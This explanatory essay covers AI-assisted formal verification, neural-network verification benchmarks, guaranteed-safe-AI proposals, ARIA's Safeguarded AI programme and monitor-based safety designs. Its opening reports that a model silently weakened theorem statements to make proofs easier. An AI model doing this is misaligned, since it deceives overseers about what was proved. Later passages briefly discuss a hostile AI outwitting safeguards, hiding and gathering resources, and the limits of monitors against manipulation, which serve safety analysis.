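The CompCert port shows how much one expert can accomplish with the help of agents. Of the 1,071 messages from people to the agents, 951 organised the work and 117 reviewed or discussed technical points. Only three proposed a technical solution, and an agent had to correct one of those.

However, a person who didn't know what a theorem about a compiler should state might have accepted a project with 1,091 empty statements. Paraskevopoulou also found that the model silently weakened statements to make them easier to prove, and concludes that careful human review remains essential. Agents reduce the need for people who can write proofs more than the need for people who can tell when a proof is worthless.

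### Getting existing code into a prover

Most software is written in languages that proof assistants can't read directly, so a tool has to translate it first. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) tried this on Rust code from two cryptographic projects, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. They translated the code into Lean with Aeneas and Hax, and used two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, to help with the proofs.

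One function sets how much a cryptographic check may shrink its data in a single round by returning the smallest of several limits. If the size is 10, the target is 4 and the maximum step is 3, it returns 3. The team stated six theorems about the function. In February 2026, Aleph proved two of them, that the result never exceeds the maximum step and that it never goes past the target. The other four were still unproved in the public code in May.

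The AI provers were good at following a program through its branches and at simple arithmetic. People had to find loop invariants, choose the right algebraic facts and decide what to assume about outside code. Later systems need less of this help. EasyProver, for example, can find many loop invariants itself. But people still have to decide what to assume about outside code, because a prover can't check whether an assumption is true of software it doesn't have access to.

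The tools Aeneas and Hax and the mathematical libraries required different versions of Lean, so the team couldn't use them together in one project. The maintainers had to coordinate to fix this. Even then, the work with Hax used Lean 4.26.0 and the work with Aeneas used 4.28.0. At one point, Aeneas and another library also each had a lemma with the same name, so no file could import both.

Aeneas couldn't translate some of the production code, such as functions that work with many types of number. In one case, the team wrote a simpler version for a single type and verified that. They say the two versions are equivalent, but the proof covers only the simpler one. The method also excludes Rust code marked "unsafe", for which the compiler can't guarantee memory safety.

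A translator can also change what a program means. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) identifies three kinds of mismatch between Rust programs and the versions Hax produces for the verifier F\*. Klaus and colleagues used Hax only for simple functions, where they considered it reliable. Cryspen, which makes Hax, warns in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a proof about F\* code does not unconditionally apply to the program people run.

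For old software in C or C++, verifying the compiled program can avoid the need for a translator. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about existing libraries are the best evidence that legacy code is becoming accessible to verification. But proving more than the absence of crashes requires a specification, and the people who knew what an old program was supposed to do may have left.

### Rival definitions of the same language

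Aeneas and Hax can both translate the same Rust function into Lean, but they represent its result and possible failures differently, so a theorem about one translation doesn't automatically apply to the other. Galois calls this wider problem "Formal Babel". The C language is a much larger case, with dozens of incompatible definitions.

Galois wants every major programming language to have a single extensible definition that covers even the odd behaviour real programs rely on. AI could help write it and connect older definitions to it. The CompCert port doesn't show that AI can do this, because it copies one definition of C into a second proof assistant without reconciling it with the others. People would also still have to agree on which definition to adopt, even with better provers.

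### Concurrent programs

When parts of a program run at the same time, the result can depend on whose step comes first. Suppose a counter stands at 5, and two threads each read it, add 1 and write back the result. If both read 5 before either writes, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. The two reads and two writes can happen in six possible orders, and four of them lose an update. For two threads with n steps each, the number of orders is

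(2n)!/(n!)².

Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. A proof doesn't go through these orders one by one, but it needs invariants that hold whatever the other threads do between a given thread's steps.

AI may be good at finding such invariants, but hardly anyone has measured this. The Vero benchmark contains no concurrent programs, Anthropic and Theorem assumed a single thread, and even seL4's proofs assume a single processor core. Most large systems combine concurrency with changing codebases, ambiguous specifications and interactions with the operating system. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists all four among the features that future benchmarks need to capture.

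### Who pays for proofs?

A proof can become worthwhile when it takes less time and effort. Ochem put off the SPARK repair for years, then did it once an agent could finish it in an hour. But as Kleppmann pointed out, users suffer much of the harm from bugs, so a developer may still decline a proof that takes little work, especially if somebody has to maintain it afterwards.

Shared code makes this worse. At least two products, RISC Zero and SP1, depend on Plonky3, so the company behind each would benefit if the other paid to verify it. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, funded Klaus and colleagues' work instead. Outside funding can pay to verify a few important components, but it won't cover proofs about an ordinary company's billing system.

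Customers also need a way to recognise a good proof. If they can't tell a strong specification from a trivial one, they have no reason to pay more for the strong one, and sellers have little reason to write it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a forum post, calls worthless proofs "proofslop" and proposes training newcomers to spot them. It also suggests a competition in which AI companies try to make software harder to attack, possibly with other teams trying to break in. Customers could understand the results without reading a specification.

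## How far can proofs reach into AI models and the physical world?

When a language model writes a program and a proof about it, the theorem is about the program, so it holds even if the model is unreliable. A theorem that the model never gives dangerous advice would be much harder to prove. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal and Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries concern ordinary code. Amazon's policy checks on agents apply to the gateway rather than the language model behind it.

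A proof about an ordinary program can follow its instructions, each of which has a purpose. A neural network instead consists of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs are good enough. It is still a mathematical function, so researchers can prove theorems about it, but the networks are often very large, and for many tasks nobody can say exactly what to prove.

### Bounding a network's output

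A neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions, layer after layer. The most common of these functions, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. A typical verification problem is to determine whether the output can leave a safe range when each input stays within a given range.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each intermediate value in turn. Take a tiny network with one input:

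y = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x), for x between 0.9 and 1.1.

Here 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and relu leaves these values unchanged because they are positive. Similarly, relu(x) lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The smallest possible difference is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the method gives the range [−0.3, 0.3] for y.

The true range is narrower. Both relus leave their inputs unchanged, so y = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval is three times as wide as the true range because the method does not record that both terms contain the same x. To reach 0.3, x would have to be 1.1 in the first term and 0.9 in the second. The interval is still safe to use because it always contains the true range. For example, it proves that y stays below 0.5, but it is too wide to show whether y stays below 0.15.

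Cutting the input range into pieces gives tighter bounds. For x between 0.9 and 1.0, intervals give y between −0.2 and 0.1, and for x between 1.0 and 1.1, they give −0.1 to 0.2. Together, these prove that y stays within [−0.2, 0.2], and four pieces would narrow this to [−0.15, 0.15]. But even a small colour image has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so halving every range would create 2³⁰⁷² cases, a number with 925 digits.

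The leading tools therefore bound each value with straight-line functions of the original inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, this keeps the connection between the two terms and gives the exact answer, x − 1. If a relu's input z could be either negative or positive, the tool has to approximate. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 is never below relu(z), but at z = 0 it gives 0.5 instead of the true value, 0.

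If the approximations don't settle the question, the tool considers negative and positive z separately, since relu is exactly a straight line in each case. Thirty undecided relus can produce more than a billion combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete for relu networks, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

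### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and adds new errors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with a layer that replaces two values, a and b, with a + b and a − b. Both a and b lie between −1 and 1. After two such layers, the first value is

(a + b) + (a − b) = 2a,

which lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation puts a + b and a − b each between −2 and 2, and their sum between −4 and 4, which is twice the true width. Every further pair of layers doubles the excess again. After 20 layers, the interval is 1,024 times too wide.

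*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that in untrained networks without ReLUs, the ratio of the output range's true width to the width of the computed interval typically shrinks exponentially with depth. Developers can train a network so that its intervals stay tight, but this restricts the weights so much that the network becomes less accurate.

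Better methods reduce the problem but need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saved memory by using plain intervals in parts of some networks. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers of 256 units and by up to 792 in one network with six layers.

### What the best tools can verify

An annual contest measures progress in verifying neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

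| Task | Parameters per network | Proved by the winner | Refuted by the winner | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | About 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | About 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
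| Classifying large images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights. Size isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to verify, as the table shows. The winner proved all the VGGNet16 problems, which ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values, but it proved nothing about the traffic-sign networks, which are less than a seventieth of the size.

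Most of the image problems involve checking whether a network still gives the right answer after small changes to a picture. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. With changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

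Language models are transformers, a type of network that is harder to analyse. The contest's main image-recognition test for transformers uses two models with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, tens of thousands of times as many.

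*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing one mechanism in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, with a simple symbolic program. The researchers then proved several properties of the resulting three-connection circuit over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. They state that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

Accepting the contest's proofs also requires trusting more software than accepting a Lean proof, because the tools do not have to produce a proof that a separate program could check. The organisers hope to require this eventually. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once.

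### Why "harmless" has no agreed specification

Engineers can specify what some networks should do. The collision-avoidance networks in the contest take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can therefore require that the network not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Language is harder, as the contest's sentence problems show. One of the networks has to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each such question, researchers generated rewordings and used a separate model to turn each one into a point of 30 numbers. They took the smallest box containing all the points. The property to verify is that the network recognises every point in the box as such a question.

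This statement is precise, but it only approximates what people want. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover the model that turns sentences into numbers. The winner refuted the property for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the networks have only about 4,000 parameters.

For a general language model, the theorem would have to look something like this:

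for every conversation c, the model's reply to c does not belong to H,

where H is the set of harmful replies. Nobody knows how to define H. A list of household chemicals that give off toxic gas when mixed can protect a family or help a poisoner. The words are the same, so H would have to depend on who reads them and what that person does next. A ban on certain words would block history lessons and let through a dangerous recipe that avoided them. True statements can also do harm if somebody presents them out of context.

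Developers could use a second AI model as a judge and define H as whatever it rejects. This makes the theorem precise, but the judge's mistakes then become part of the specification. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of an ARIA research programme, treats this partly as a social problem and proposes ways for the people affected to deliberate over specifications.

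### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a general method in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

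Suppose an AI steers a warehouse robot. The world model describes how fast the robot can move, how well it brakes and how people walk around. The specification requires that the robot never hit anyone, or that the chance of a collision stay below a chosen limit. The verifier must prove that the AI's decisions satisfy this requirement in every situation the world model allows.

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title of their paper. AGI means AI that can match people at almost any task. They argued that a very intelligent system might outwit a safeguard that only seemed strong, but could never do what mathematics proves impossible. Their examples included DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time.

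The argument is sound as far as the proof extends, but a proof that a lock opens only with the right key doesn't stop a clever intruder from persuading someone to hand it over.

### Proofs about models of the world

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about a program as an abstract text, but can only gather evidence about what it will do when it runs on a physical machine. A program that provably adds numbers correctly can still give the wrong sum on an overheated chip.

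Many computer scientists reacted angrily, but seL4's developers acknowledge the same limit by listing correct hardware among their assumptions. Engineers can accept that assumption because it is narrow and they can test it on many identical chips.

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a theorem about harm in the world requires assumptions that are far too broad. As an example of what works, Dickson cites the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, which engineers checked with a formal tool, though they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

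Human bodies and minds are harder to model than cars. Dickson argues that proving in general that a virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

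Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not to solve the modelling problem in time. Experts have worked on models of biology for decades without completing them, and an AI that could do much better than experts would already pose the danger the proofs were meant to prevent. Since then, AI has done in weeks proof-writing that would take experts years, so forecasts based on human effort look less reliable. But it may take years of experiments to expose a faulty model of the body, whereas a proof checker can reject a faulty proof within minutes or hours.

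The public might also be unable to use the proofs. Someone who buys a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone who chats with an AI over the internet can't tell which system is answering. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require intensive, continual inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann also lists as an unsolved problem how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are dealing with.

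Dickson is right about broad guarantees, but some of the proposals are narrower. Tegmark and Omohundro's synthesiser only has to reject orders for certain pathogens. It could do this by comparing each order with a list of known sequences, without simulating a human body. It would miss new pathogens but still prevent some attacks.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers even a small language model far too large for verification tools. Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, although computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proofs that ignore rounding are irrelevant. This seems too strong if the proof leaves a comfortable margin for rounding errors. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, does account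 for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. He thinks it would be better to list the possible dangers and investigate each one directly. Proving that synthetic DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

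The talk supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. Explicit programs are unlikely to outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies would keep using neural networks for them. Restricting AI to tools that answer questions and never act would not last either, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer automatically.

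### Systems designed for proof

Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify every possible system, because people can design systems whose safety is provable. Omohundro's main concern is infrastructure that can withstand attacks by AI: software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and chips that limit how much computing power an AI can use. An untrusted AI could help design these as long as it supplied proofs.

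Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events and that engineers have reliable models based on them. But engineers often have to measure how a material behaves because they can't calculate it from particle physics, and their measurements apply only to conditions like those they tested.

Small control systems show that designing for proof can work. A Lyapunov function assigns a number, somewhat like an energy, to each state of a system. If the controller always lowers this number until the system reaches the desired state, the system must settle there. Finding a suitable function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so Ammann considers letting AI learn such functions promising. The drone problems in the 2026 contest are of this type, and the winner settled all 80.

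Fetzer's objection applies even there. Ladner and colleagues explain that a small neural network, trained to imitate the equations of motion, represents the drone's physics. The network approximates the equations, which approximate a real drone's motion.

Omohundro's reply is most convincing for things like locks, firewalls and chips, whose jobs people can describe completely, and less so for a general-purpose agent. Somebody might prove that an email program withstands every attack in a given model, but proving that its messages never trigger an unknown fault in another company's server would require a description of every server on the internet. Omohundro also acknowledged that a hostile AI might hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure.

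### What no verifier can do

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that if some programs have a given property of what programs do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. This does not rule out formal verification, because some individual programs can still be proved to have the property.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain password. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P silently and prints the password if P finishes. A perfect checker would approve the new program exactly when P runs forever. It could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

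Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. A checker may still approve some programs, reject others and leave the rest undecided, as practical tools do. For instance, it is easy to prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops never prints the password. A network with a fixed number of inputs and layers always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not make verifying it impossible, though verification may be extremely slow. The theorem is more relevant to agents that can write and run arbitrary programs.

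Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a different limit. Hasan considers single interactions, each consisting of an input, an output and a policy. The complexity of an interaction is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem is about statements of this form:

interaction x complies with its policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n.

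Hasan shows that for any sound proof system, once n is large enough, the system can't prove that any particular string x needs a program of more than n binary digits to print it. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of these, then print x. Suppose the search program takes 10,000 binary digits, plus about 20 to specify that n is 1,000,000. It would print x using about 10,020 digits, although x had been proved to need more than a million.

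Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the difficulty is in proving that an interaction is complex, and a verifier only has to prove that it complies. If the policy requires the output to be a copy of the input, the verifier can simply compare the two, even if they are a million random digits long. Some policies do have unprovable cases, such as one that requires the output to be a program that never finishes, but that already follows from the work of Gödel and Turing and doesn't depend on the interaction's complexity.

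Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, much as Necula's scheme attached one to each program. Neither theorem prevents this, because developers can choose a design for which proofs exist and reject any output without one.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

Dalrymple became the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which set out in 2024 to put the idea of guaranteed safe AI into practice. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

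In 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build mathematical models of those chains, which suggests how much work a world model takes. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a total budget of £59 million. Eight new cybersecurity projects are receiving £22 million to test whether AI can help verify real software and hardware, including systems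 for containing AI agents.

Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme, which ends in late 2027. Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA still hopes to move from software to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. It made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change does not show that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. However, the programme will produce less evidence about such guarantees than ARIA originally planned.

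### A proved limit around an unproved model

Engineers can also leave the AI model unverified and prove something about the system that contains it. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the proof covers their combined behaviour. In the warehouse robot, the main controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. The monitor would check whether the network can still safely stay in control and, if not, hand over to a simple backup controller that brakes.

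Suppose the robot's top speed is v metres per second, its brakes slow it by at least b metres per second every second, and the monitor runs every t seconds. The monitor leaves the network in control only if the nearest fixed obstacle is at least

vt + v²/(2b)

metres away. If v is 4, t is 0.5 and b is 2, this comes to 2 + 4 = 6 metres. The robot travels at most 2 metres before the next check, and the backup controller can then stop it within another 4. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so developers can replace the network without proving anything again. The verified geofence that kept Boeing's helicopter inside a set area worked on the same principle.

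The guarantee depends on what the sensors measure. If the distance reading can be wrong by half a metre, the monitor needs a limit of 6.5 metres. If the reading can also be 0.2 seconds old, the robot may have moved another 0.8 metres, so the limit rises to 7.3 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers up to 3.75 metres in the 2.5 seconds before the robot stops, which raises the limit to just over 11 metres.

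The robot also needs an accurate value for its braking deceleration, b. On a wet floor, b might be 1 instead of 2, so the robot would need 8 metres to stop instead of 4. If it used the original 6-metre limit, it could hit the obstacle at nearly 3 metres per second. This wouldn't disprove the theorem, which assumes the braking deceleration of a dry floor.

Ammann suggests checking during operation whether observations still match the world model. For example, if the robot slows less than expected during gentle braking, the monitor could lower the robot's top speed. This helps only if the mismatch shows up before an emergency. An attacker who can fake the readings may be able to hide the mismatch, just as a false navigation signal could mislead a geofence about a helicopter's position.

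A laser scanner measures the distance to anything that reflects its light, but a camera usually needs a neural network to recognise a person. If the monitor relies on that network, the network becomes part of the trusted base and the original problem returns. Existing tools may be able to prove that small changes to a particular image do not affect the result, but they can't prove that the network will recognise every person, because nobody can define in pixels what a person looks like.

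The method also requires a safe fallback. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup controller that can keep it flying and land it. For an AI agent on a computer, the monitor can refuse an action. This works for limits on things software can measure, such as which files the agent opens or how much money it transfers. No sensor can reliably measure whether the agent's advice is manipulative, so a monitor can't enforce a proved limit on manipulation.
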